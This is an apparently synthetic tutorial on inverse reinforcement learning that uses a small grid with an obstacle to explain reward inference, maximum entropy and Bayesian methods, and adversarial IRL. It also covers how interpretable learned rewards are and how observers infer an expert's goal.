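# Inferring Goals and Obstacles from Expert Demonstrations, and Whether the Learned Rewards Can Be Interpreted

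## What a demonstration shows and what has to be inferred

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent can do, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, an agent such as a driver, a pilot or a pedestrian supplies examples of behaviour, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would make those examples a sensible way to act. The observed agent is usually called the expert, and each recording a demonstration.

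A demonstration contains only states and actions. It shows where the expert went, but we have to infer whether a given place was the destination, a pleasant stop on the way, or part of a detour around a wall. That inference can be wrong even if it correctly predicts all of the expert's movements.

### A small grid and its vocabulary

A 5-by-5 grid can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Columns are numbered from left to right and rows from bottom to top. The expert starts at S, square (1,3), and heads for the goal G at (5,3). An obstacle X is at (3,3), directly between S and G.

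```
row 5   .  .  .  .  .
row 4   .  .  .  .  .
row 3   S  .  X  .  G
row 2   .  .  .  .  .
row 1   .  .  .  .  .
col     1  2  3  4  5
```

Each step moves the expert one square up, down, left or right and carries a penalty of 1. An episode (one attempt at the task) ends when the expert reaches the goal or after six steps, whichever comes first.

Such a set-up is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines an MDP by its states, its actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule, a reward function, a time limit, and a discount factor that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. On the grid, the states are the squares, the reward is −1 per step, and the discount factor is 1, so a late step counts as much as an early one. The transition rule, or dynamics, is trivial here, since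 "right" from (1,3) always leads to (2,3). In general it is a probability distribution, because the same action can lead to different states, as when a wheel slips or a gust hits a helicopter. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. If there is a time limit, the policy may also depend on the number of steps left. For example, at (2,3) the expert has time for a detour with five steps left, but with three it can only go right. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the expert.

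A feature is a measured property of a state or action, such as the distance to the nearest wall. Designers often build the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + wₖφₖ(s,a), where each φ is a feature and each w is a weight that the algorithm has to find. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used this kind of reward to model taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, including miles on interstates and the number of hard left turns, so the algorithm had to find little more than 22 weights for a network of more than 300,000 road segments.

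A goal is a state or set of states that the expert is trying to reach. A constraint is a state, action or feature value that the expert must avoid regardless of the reward, and an obstacle, such as a wall, is a constraint on location. A constraint differs from a large penalty, which the expert would accept if doing so led to a large enough reward.

If we ignore the obstacle, the straight route from S to G takes four steps. No route takes five, because every step away from the straight route needs another step to undo it. Thirty-one routes take six steps. Three of these go back one square along row 3 and then carry on, and the other 28 contain one step up and one step down. Only eight of these 32 routes avoid (3,3). To avoid it, the expert has to leave row 3 in column 1 or 2, pass above or below the square, and return in column 4 or 5, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 routes.

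### An expert who sometimes errs

A perfectly rational expert with a clear path would walk straight across every time, and a single six-step demonstration would then be inexplicable. People in complicated tasks do not behave like that. The usual remedy is to assume a noisily rational expert (also called Boltzmann-rational), who takes better options with exponentially higher probability but sometimes errs. Ziebart and colleagues apply the idea to whole routes:

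P(route) = exp(total reward of the route) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all available routes, which makes the probabilities add to 1. Routes with equal totals are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by e, about 2.72. The straight route on the grid has weight e⁻⁴, and each of the other 31, which take six steps, has weight e⁻⁶. The straight route is therefore e² ≈ 7.39 times as likely as any one six-step route, and Z is 7.39 + 31 = 38.39 in units of e⁻⁶.

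| Routes, with the obstacle ignored | Number | Total reward | Share of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 1 | −4 | 19% |
| One step back along row 3 | 3 | −6 | 8% |
| One up, one down, entering (3,3) | 20 | −6 | 52% |
| One up, one down, missing (3,3) | 8 | −6 | 21% |

If nothing stood at (3,3), 79% of behaviour would cross it, so if an expert never crosses it, that needs an explanation. Constraint inference starts from this difference between expected and observed behaviour.

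The 79% depends on the size of the step penalty as well as on the grid. It would be 91% if the penalty were 2 per step instead of 1, and 75% if there were no penalty, because all 32 routes would then be equally likely. The size of the reward therefore also measures how reliable the expert is. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) separates the two with a noise parameter, σ. The expert becomes perfectly rational as σ shrinks to zero.

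Predictions also depend on whether the noise applies to whole routes or to single actions. Bayesian IRL, a family of methods that infers a probability distribution over rewards, has commonly applied it to each action separately: the expert picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of the best total reward still attainable after it. On the grid, this sends about 94% of trips through (3,3), because a first step up is valued only by its best continuation, however many six-step routes begin with it. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the effect with three equally good roads between two towns, where two of the roads share their first stretch. Noise on whole routes gives each road a third of the traffic, while noise on single actions gives the separate road half and the others a quarter each. The gap was modest on real taxi trips, where the route-level model's best guess matched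 at least 90% of the distance on 53% of the withheld trips, compared with 50% for the action-level model.

It is harder to say what the randomness represents. Gleave and Toyer treat it as random mistakes. Rawat and Rust show that economists derive the same choice probabilities from an expert who makes no mistakes but responds to things the observer cannot see. A six-step trip across an empty grid might be a mistake, or the expert might have been avoiding a puddle on (2,3) that the observer couldn't see. The difference hardly matters for predicting routes, but it does matter for deciding what the expert wanted. The formula is still in regular use. For example, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on it to recover the rewards behind payment fraud.

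### Why infer a reward at all

The inverse problem was studied before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criterion functions would lead to a given optimal policy, and solved some simple cases. A year later Rudolf Kalman studied the question for linear systems with quadratic costs. Rawat and Rust trace inverse optimal control, the control-theory branch of the subject, to him. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem to machine learning. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they also identified the central difficulty, that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

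Behavioural cloning is a simpler option if the aim is only to repeat the expert's behaviour. It fits a policy directly to the recorded pairs of states and actions, without assuming that the expert has a goal. Ng and Russell sought a reward instead, both to model how humans and animals learn and to build an agent that acts well. They also thought a reward often describes behaviour more compactly than a policy does. This is true on the grid, where a policy needs an entry for every square but the task can be described by a penalty per step, a goal and a wall.

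*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) makes the argument that carries most weight with practitioners, which is that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies. Suppose the expert on the grid always goes up, along row 4 and down again. If the obstacle is removed, a copy of that policy still climbs to row 4, whereas an agent that plans with the true cost of 1 per step walks straight across. If the agent starts at (1,1), where the expert never stood, the copy has no demonstrated action to follow.

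Economists use inferred preferences in the same way, without building an agent. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest and has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. The researchers estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the existing tax, then computed how they would respond to other taxes. In their calculations, combining a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and reduced pollution.

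Arora and Doshi somewhat overstate the case for transfer, though. Rawat and Rust warn that a reward learned from city driving may reflect facts about city traffic as well as the driver's preferences, and that a car using it can then fail on country roads much as a copied policy would. A learned reward has the advantage in transfer only if it represents the task correctly, and it can fit the demonstrations without doing so.

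### Three meanings of "interpretable"

People want to look inside learned rewards, but calling a reward "interpretable" can mean that a person can read it, that its parts match real features of the task, or that those parts drive behaviour. A reward can have one of these properties without another.

Most definitions of interpretability focus on readability. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines it by how easily people can understand and diagnose a reward function. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write candidate rewards as program code and an evolutionary search to repeatedly improve them against the expert's trajectories. Readable forms can reduce performance, so *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) leaves the reward in whatever form training produced and explains it afterwards.

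On the grid, a reward can be easy to read and still be wrong about the task. Suppose the one recorded demonstration goes up, right four times, and down, and somebody fits a reward that gives −1 for every step and +1 for every square entered in row 4. The demonstrated route scores −6 + 5 = −1, the next best routes score −2, and the straight one scores −4, so the reward fits the demonstration perfectly. But the task offers no bonus for row 4, and it has a wall that the reward leaves out. If the wall is removed, an agent with this reward still goes up to row 4, so it does no better than a copy of the policy. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) reports something similar in trained systems, where learned rewards often relied on contingent aspects of the environment.

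A third term, −10 for entering (3,3), would be readable and match the obstacle exactly. But deleting it would not change the best route, because the bonus for row 4 already keeps the agent off that square. Anyone who saw the term would naturally but wrongly conclude that it explains the detour. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) describes a learned reward as an explanation of human preferences, a norm for the agent, and a causal link between the two. On the grid, the reward as a whole does cause the agent's route, but that doesn't establish which of its terms affect the route.

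A reward can become hard to read without changing how it ranks routes. If each square is assigned an arbitrary number, and the change in that number is added to the reward for each step, the uniform reward of −1 per step becomes a table of nearly eighty unrelated-looking values. The additions have the same total along every route from S to G, so the ranking of routes stays the same. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, do the opposite by converting a learned reward into a simpler equivalent before plotting it. They report that the simpler version is often much easier to understand.

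### What the user has to supply

In the standard setup, as in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), an IRL algorithm receives a set of expert trajectories and an MDP that is complete except for its reward, so the user has to supply the states and dynamics. The algorithm needs the dynamics to work out what else the expert could have done. For example, the 79% on the grid was calculated from a list of all 32 routes. The user's choices can determine in advance whether the algorithm can infer an obstacle. If the dynamics already make (3,3) impassable, only eight routes exist, and an expert who takes one of them reveals nothing about that square.

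The expert's actions also depend on their beliefs about the dynamics. An expert who wrongly thinks (3,3) is blocked produces the same recordings as one who faces a real wall. Most methods assume that the expert's beliefs are accurate, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption.

The choice of features limits which rewards can be inferred. If the only features are "number of steps" and "squares entered in row 4", no choice of weights can express a wall at (3,3), and the fictitious prize in row 4 is the best available explanation of the detour. Arora and Doshi cite a well-known helicopter flight project that learned a pilot's preferences over 24 features. A neural network can learn features from raw data, so the user doesn't have to choose them, but readers usually can't tell what the learned features are.

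The last assumption needed is a model of the expert. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that an algorithm cannot infer a reward from a policy without assuming how the two are related, and that in humans the true relationship is very complex. How much a demonstration reveals depends on the model chosen. If the expert is perfectly rational, a six-step trip across an empty grid proves that the expert cares about something besides the number of steps. Under the noisy model with a penalty of 1 per step, such trips make up 81% of behaviour, so they are only weak evidence that the expert cares about anything else.

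## Fitting a reward function to demonstrations

Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, so an IRL algorithm needs a rule for choosing one. Researchers proposed the main rules between 2000 and 2018, and later methods mostly refine or combine them.

### A linear programme for a complete policy

The first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* takes a complete policy as its input, with the expert's action in every state, and assumes that this policy is optimal. The unknown is R, a list with one reward per state. Let P* be the table of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, Pₐ the same table under some other action a, and γ the discount factor. Following the policy from each state then earns v = R + γP*v, which rearranges to v = (I − γP*)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal exactly when the expert's action always leads to next states that are worth at least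 as much, on average, as those any other action leads to:

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, satisfies all of these inequalities. Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences. The reward should separate the expert's action from the next best one by as wide a margin as possible, and it should be zero in most states. A penalty λ on the total size of the rewards enforces the second preference, and a cap on each reward keeps the margin finite. Because every piece is linear, a standard solver can find the best solution. A larger λ leaves fewer rewarded states, and above a critical value the solution is zero everywhere, so the number of apparent goals on the map depends partly on the user's choice of λ.

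*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) rewrote the programme so that about thirty lines of Python can specify and solve it. The method was tested on a 16-by-16 grid where 10% of moves go in a random direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 means the same pattern, and unrelated rewards score around 0). The best action under the recovered reward matched the best action under the true reward in 94% of squares, and the solver took 1.65 seconds. The conditions were favourable because the algorithm was given the right action in all 256 squares. By contrast, one trip over the top of the obstacle on the 5-by-5 grid shows the expert's action in only six of the 25 squares.

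Zhu and colleagues cut recorded trajectories into segments and require the expert to be optimal only within the squares visited in each segment. In a snake game on a 48-by-48 grid, the square with the highest estimated reward was the true target in every segment. However, they gave the algorithm the times when the target moved. Each segment ended as the snake reached its target, so picking the last square of each segment would have worked about as well.

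Ng and Russell proposed a different method for recorded trajectories, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains it step by step. The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies and looks for feature weights that make the expert's average total reward exceed the candidates' by as much as possible. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats the process.

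### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept this loop but did not try to recover the true reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s). The expected total reward of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where the feature counts μ(π) are the average amounts of each feature the policy accumulates, with later amounts discounted. Two policies with the same feature counts earn the same expected total for any weights. If their counts are within a distance ε of each other, their totals differ by at most ε for any weight vector of length 1 or less. So a learner that matches the expert's feature counts can do as well as the expert without knowing the expert's weights, provided the features cover everything the expert cared about.

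The algorithm stops when no weights separate the expert from the candidate policies by more than ε. It returns the policies, and the user either picks one or mixes them at random so that their average counts match the expert's. Abbeel and Ng state that the weights need not be correct.

Their driving experiment gives examples of such weights. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated all five recognisably. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for careful driving and +0.234 for hitting as many cars as possible, both of which are easy to read and make sense. In a third style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The weights for that style were +0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left and −0.51 for the right. The car drove correctly, but someone reading the weights would conclude that the driver preferred the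 left lane to the right, when nothing in the style distinguishes the two.

Matching feature counts also doesn't determine the learner's behaviour. Suppose an expert on the small grid always detours along row 4, and the only features are the number of steps and whether the route enters (3,3). A learner that always passes below the obstacle instead matches the expert's counts exactly, and so does one that alternates between the two routes.

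### Maximum entropy and its gradient

Ziebart and colleagues resolved this ambiguity by choosing the probability distribution over routes with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, among those that match the expert's feature counts. In the example above, each of the eight detours gets a probability of one eighth.

Write f(ζ) for the feature counts of a route ζ and f̃ for their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Give each feature a multiplier θ and the second condition a multiplier c, and set the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero:

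−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + c = 0, so P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

This is the formula for a noisily rational expert, with the multipliers θ as the reward weights. The derivation requires no assumptions about why experts err or about their behaviour beyond the feature counts.

Fitting θ means making the demonstrations as probable as possible. Their average log-probability is L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and since Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all routes, the derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's own expected feature count. Hence

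∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ|θ) f(ζ)

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If taxi drivers use interstates more than the model predicts, the weight on interstates goes up. The fit is complete when the counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies here. When the dynamics are deterministic, every local maximum of L is also a global maximum. Zhu and colleagues describe most IRL formulations other than Ng and Russell's as lacking this property, but maximum entropy with a weighted sum of features has it.

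The algorithm runs in a loop:

1. Solve for the policy. Working backwards from the end of the episode, add up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state. The probability of an action is its share of that sum.
2. Count features. Starting from the initial state, push probability forward through the policy and the dynamics to get the expected visits to each state, and from these the expected feature counts.
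3. Update the weights: θ ← θ + α(f̃ − expected counts), where α is a step size.
4. Repeat until the counts agree.

On the small grid, with no obstacle and a penalty of 1 per step, the backward pass gives a 74% chance that the first step goes right and 13% each for up and down. There are only 32 routes, so we could get the same figures by listing them all. But the number of routes grows exponentially with their length, and the two passes avoid listing them.

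The 2008 version is only approximate when actions have random outcomes. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth −10. The 2008 backward pass averages the exponentiated values, which makes the action worth log(0.5 + 0.5e⁻¹⁰) ≈ −0.7, although its expected value is −5. The modelled expert therefore behaves as if the better outcome were almost certain. Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which counts the randomness in the expert's choices but not in the world. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular formulation of IRL.

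In the Pittsburgh taxi data, the model's best guess matched the real route for 79% of the distance on average. A model that always picked the fastest route matched 72%, so IRL improved on a sensible default, but not by much. Rawat and Rust write that the method predicted nearly 80% of paths correctly, but the 79% figure is an average share of distance.

### A wall as an ever larger penalty

Now let the algorithm look for the obstacle at (3,3). Keep the known penalty of 1 per step and add one feature, "the route ever enters (3,3)", with weight w. (A feature that counted visits would charge four of the 32 routes twice.) In units of e⁻⁶, the routes that cross the square have a combined weight of 30.39 when w = 0, and the eight that miss it have a weight of 8. The model's share of crossings is therefore

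P(w) = 30.39eʷ / (30.39eʷ + 8)

| w | Combined weight of crossing routes | Predicted share of crossings | Expert's share | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.39 | 0.79 | 0 | −0.79 |
| −3 | 1.51 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.16 |
| −6 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |

No finite weight makes the predicted share exactly zero, so the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, and w falls without limit. With a step size of 1, w is about −5.9 after 100 updates, −8.2 after 1,000 and −10.5 after 10,000. The algorithm finds the wall in that it penalises the right square, but the size of the penalty depends on how many updates it runs.

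The standard remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights. If we subtract λ|w| from the average log-probability, the fitted weight is the one at which the predicted share of crossings equals λ. That gives w ≈ −3.5 for λ = 0.1 and w ≈ −5.9 for λ = 0.01. If (3,3) instead holds a puddle that the expert walks through on one trip in ten, the fitted weight without regularisation is also about −3.5, so we can't tell from the weight alone whether a square is impassable or just unpleasant. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result that ties the strength of the regulariser to the uncertainty in the feature counts. Under that rule, the wall's penalty grows as demonstrations accumulate, while the puddle's settles at a fixed value. A user with enough data could check for this difference. Constraint inference, by contrast, treats the square as forbidden from the outset.

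Extreme penalties also cause problems in practice. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared three algorithms on a sailing task where the true weight for heading into the wind was −100,000 and the other weights were between −1 and −4. The expert's average total was −11.76. A method that fits the probability of each action matched that total. A feature-matching method chose the expert's action in 84% of states but scored about −15,440, because a few of its other actions went into the wind.

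### One reward or a distribution over rewards

A fitted weight of −5.9 looks like a measurement, although the demonstrations support −8 or −50 just as well. Bayesian IRL makes this visible. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to start from a prior distribution over rewards and update it on the expert's actions:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × ∏ᵢ exp(αQ*(sᵢ,aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(sᵢ,b))

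In the action-level noise model, Q*(s,a) is the highest total reward still attainable after taking action a in state s, and α represents confidence in the expert.

We can compare this with the earlier fit by keeping the route-level model and assuming that ten trips all avoid (3,3). The probability that all ten do so is below one in a million at w = 0, 18% at w = −3, 91% at w = −6 and over 99% at w = −10. The trips therefore rule out weights near zero but barely constrain how far below −6 the weight lies. The posterior mean is about −12 under a uniform prior from −20 to 20, and about −52 under one from −100 to 100. The lower end of the posterior comes from the prior, which readers can see from the full posterior but not from the mean alone.

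The prior can also encode knowledge about the task. For problems where a few states are goals and the rest are worth little, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that peaks at the high and low ends of the reward range. They also prove that Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours values near zero, if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The linear programme's preference for sparse rewards is therefore an assumption about the world, which the Bayesian version makes explicit.

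This approach takes a lot of computation. Its sampler, PolicyWalk, moves through the space of rewards in small steps, accepting or rejecting each step according to how probable the new reward is, and it has to update the optimal policy whenever a step changes it. Speed has remained a concern. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced another sampler, ValueWalk, and compared it with PolicyWalk and with a faster approximate method on control tasks.

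### Neural rewards and adversarial training

Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network in 2015, in a method known as deep maximum entropy IRL. The loop stays the same. For each state, the algorithm takes the expert's visits minus the model's visits and passes this difference back through the network:

∇L = Σₛ (expert visits to s − model visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ

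Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and L can now have false peaks.

Each round of this loop still requires fully solving the task with known dynamics. In 2016 Finn, Levine and Abbeel removed that requirement with guided cost learning, which estimates the model's half of the gradient from sampled trajectories. It reweights the samples to correct for the policy that produced them and improves that policy only a little between reward updates.

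Adversarial methods train a learner and a discriminator against each other. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, the discriminator is a network that learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner gets a reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The best possible discriminator outputs d_E/(d_E + d_π), where d_E and d_π are the frequencies with which the expert and learner produce a given pair. When the imitation is perfect, this equals one half for every pair that occurs, so the reward is constant across those pairs and can't be used to infer the expert's goals.

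Adversarial IRL, from Fu and colleagues in 2018, changes the discriminator so that a reward survives training. As Rawat and Rust explain, it scores each step from s to s′ as

f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and judges the step to be the expert's with probability exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π is the learner's policy. After training, the user keeps g as the reward and discards h, whose job is to absorb potential shaping (additions to the reward that leave the best policies unchanged). Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and g does too. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. The GAIL policy failed completely, whereas a robot retrained on g learned to crawl. This is good evidence that g had captured something about the task beyond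 the original gait, although a successful crawl doesn't establish that g was right everywhere.

### What the user chooses

The proof for adversarial IRL supports using a reward that depends only on the state. Ramachandran and Amir also favour such a reward because demonstrations usually contain little information about the value of individual actions, so a reward with a separate number for each action is prone to overfitting. Some tasks, however, need a reward that depends on the action. In the sailing problem, the cost depends on the direction of travel relative to the wind. On the small grid, one number per square can represent a blocked square but not a fence between (2,3) and (3,3) that the expert could walk around. Rawat and Rust point out that economic choices nearly always have action-dependent payoffs, and that changes in g and h can then offset each other. They describe a 2026 study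 of readers of serialised fiction that avoided this problem by fixing the payoff of stopping reading at zero.

Hand-made features require fewer demonstrations if the user picks them well. On a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, Abbeel and Ng found that their algorithm learned from fewer trajectories when they told it which regions carried a reward. If the features miss part of the true reward, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the part they miss. Hand-made features are also easier to read. Ziebart and colleagues could express their taxi weights in seconds per turn and per mile of each road type. By contrast, Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 Google Maps application with 360 million parameters, too many for anyone to read the reward weight by weight. It was fitted to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

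Learning from samples means the user doesn't have to write down the dynamics, which may be impossible for a walking robot or a fiction reader. But samples cover only what somebody tried. According to Rawat and Rust, methods that match the expert's visits to states leave values undetermined in states the expert never visited, and predicting behaviour under changed dynamics still requires an explicit model.

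### What a learned reward map looks like

People often plot a learned reward as a heat map, hoping to see the goal light up and the walls go dark. The maximum entropy gradient shows why the picture is usually less clear. Give each square of the small grid its own weight, starting at zero, on top of the penalty of 1 per step. The goal is known, and the only demonstration goes up, right four times, and down. With a step size of 1, the first update changes the weights as follows:

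```
row 5    0.00   0.00   0.00   0.00   0.00
row 4   +0.87  +0.79  +0.77  +0.79  +0.90
row 3   -0.08  -0.95  -0.90  -0.92   0.00
row 2   -0.13  -0.21  -0.23  -0.21  -0.10
row 1    0.00   0.00   0.00   0.00   0.00
col       1      2      3      4      5
```

High values spread along the whole demonstrated route, much like the fictitious bonus for row 4. The obstacle at (3,3) gets −0.90, but the free squares on either side of it get −0.95 and −0.92, so the map does not distinguish the obstacle from them. The goal stays at zero because every route in the model already ends there. Rows 1 and 5 keep their starting value of zero because neither the expert's routes nor the model's reach them within six steps. In a neural network, their values would depend on the random initialisation and the neighbouring squares.

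More varied demonstrations help distinguish the wall from the squares around it. If the expert used all eight detours equally often, the first update would be −0.45 at (2,3), −0.90 at (3,3) and −0.42 at (4,3), so the wall would begin to stand out. This happens because the demonstrations show the expert using the free squares next to the wall. A thousand recordings of the same detour would not have this effect.

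*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) includes a map of this kind for a 7-by-7 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and received a reward of 20 for reaching the bottom right, and a penalty of between 2 and 5 for each of the other squares. Unlike maximum entropy IRL, the paper's method infers the reward from changes in the policy of an agent that is still learning. The learned map nevertheless highlighted the goal and the squares along the best route. Some of that highlighting may be correct, since the best route presumably favours squares with smaller penalties.

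They then trained the reward network ten times on the same task. The estimates were similar for squares the agent had visited often and varied most in places it had seldom visited, such as the bottom left corner. A new agent trained on the learned reward still earned about as much as the original, 57.8 on average compared with 57.5, because it followed the same best route. An agent that started in the bottom left corner would have to plan using the estimates that varied most.

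## Inferring which goal the expert is heading for

A reward map needs a value for every square, including squares the expert never visited. If we can assume that the expert is trying to reach a place, the only unknown is which place. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, argued that people make this inference when they watch somebody move about, and modelled it as Bayesian inverse planning:

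1. List the possible goals and give each a prior probability.
2. For each goal, work out the cheapest way to reach it from every state.
3. Convert the costs into action probabilities, assuming a noisily rational expert.
4. After each observed action, multiply each goal's probability by the probability that an expert with that goal would have taken the action. Then rescale the results so that they add to 1.

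In symbols:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

This is Bayesian IRL with a narrow prior, which allows only rewards that penalize every step until the expert reaches one particular state. The environment appears in every term because the planning in step 2 requires a map, and a mistake in the map changes the inferred goal.

### One route seen by two observers

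Suppose the expert on the small grid is heading for either A = (5,3), the true goal, or B = (5,5), the top right corner, and the two are equally likely at the start. Let the probability of an action be proportional to exp(−n), where n is the number of steps still needed to reach the goal after taking it, and ignore the six-step limit. The expert's first move is up. Two observers see this move, but only the second knows about the obstacle at (3,3).

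| Observer's map | Goal | Steps left after right | After up | After down | Probability of up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | A | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.107 |
| No obstacle | B | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0.468 |
| Obstacle at (3,3) | A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.333 |
| Obstacle at (3,3) | B | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0.468 |

The first observer gives A a probability of 0.107 / (0.107 + 0.468) ≈ 0.19, and the second gives it 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.468) ≈ 0.42. They saw the same move and used the same model of the expert, so the difference comes entirely from the map.

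The gap widens as the expert continues right along row 4, then narrows when it steps down to A:

| Probability of A after | up | right | right | right | right | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle unknown | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Obstacle known | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

For the first observer, each step right brings the expert equally close to both goals, so it reveals nothing about which one the expert is heading for. The second observer knows that an expert heading for A has to stay in row 4 until it is past the obstacle, while one heading for B could have gone up to row 5 at any point, so it treats staying in row 4 as evidence for A. Because the first observer doesn't account for the obstacle, it still assigns a 37% probability to the corner being the expert's goal when the expert is standing on A.

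Baker and colleagues found that people reason about walls in much the same way. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals, two in the upper and lower right corners. When the dot went around a solid wall, participants judged the two corners about equally likely until it had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap, they judged the lower corner less likely after the same detour, because a dot going there would have gone through the gap.

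The study correlated participants' ratings with the predictions of four models. The correlation was 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal, 0.93 for one that allowed a stop on the way, 0.97 for one in which the goal could change, and 0.96 for a crude rule based only on the dot's last move. Because the crude rule did almost as well as the best model, a high correlation is weak evidence that people were inverting a planner. Trials where the last few moves fitted both corners equally well provide better evidence. In those trials, participants used the earlier part of the route and rated one corner nearly twice as likely as the other, while the crude rule predicted that the two were about equally likely.

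Allowing the goal to change also makes it easier to explain a detour where the observer knows of no wall. When the dot avoided the gap and then turned towards the lower corner anyway, the best-fitting model inferred that the dot's goal had changed. On the grid, an observer who doesn't know about the obstacle could likewise infer that the expert set out for the corner and switched to A at the last step.

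### Using an ordinary planner

Working out the cost from every state is easy with 25 squares but impossible in many larger problems. In 2010 Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this step with two calls to a standard planning program for each goal. One call finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

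P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

where β is the assumed reliability of the expert. On the grid with β = 1, starting with a move up costs an expert heading for A two extra steps if there is no obstacle, and costs one heading for B nothing. This again gives A a probability of 0.19. With the obstacle, going up costs nothing extra for either goal, so A gets 0.50 instead of 0.42. The formula compares only the best plan of each kind and ignores how many equally good plans there are, a simplification that Ramírez and Geffner point out themselves.

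Their previous method, from 2009, kept only the goals for which the observed actions belonged to an optimal plan. In their example, a walker on an 11-by-11 grid takes a wandering route that doesn't fit an optimal plan for any of six goals, so the older method would have rejected all six. The new method ranks the goals after each step and settles on the correct one by step 11.

Accuracy depends on the planner. In one test, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With an optimal planner, the word the agent was spelling was always among the most likely, but each problem took between 20 and 35 minutes. With a planner that stops at the first plan it finds, each problem took under a minute, but after half of the agent's actions, the true word was among the most likely in only 54% of problems.

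### Experts who plan badly

In all these models, the expert knows the best way to each goal and occasionally departs from it. Real people also follow plans that turn out to be bad. They may walk to a door, discover that they need a second key and turn back, or use up their only key on the wrong door and never reach the goal. Ramírez and Geffner's formula can't handle the last case, because it assumes that the goal is always achievable.

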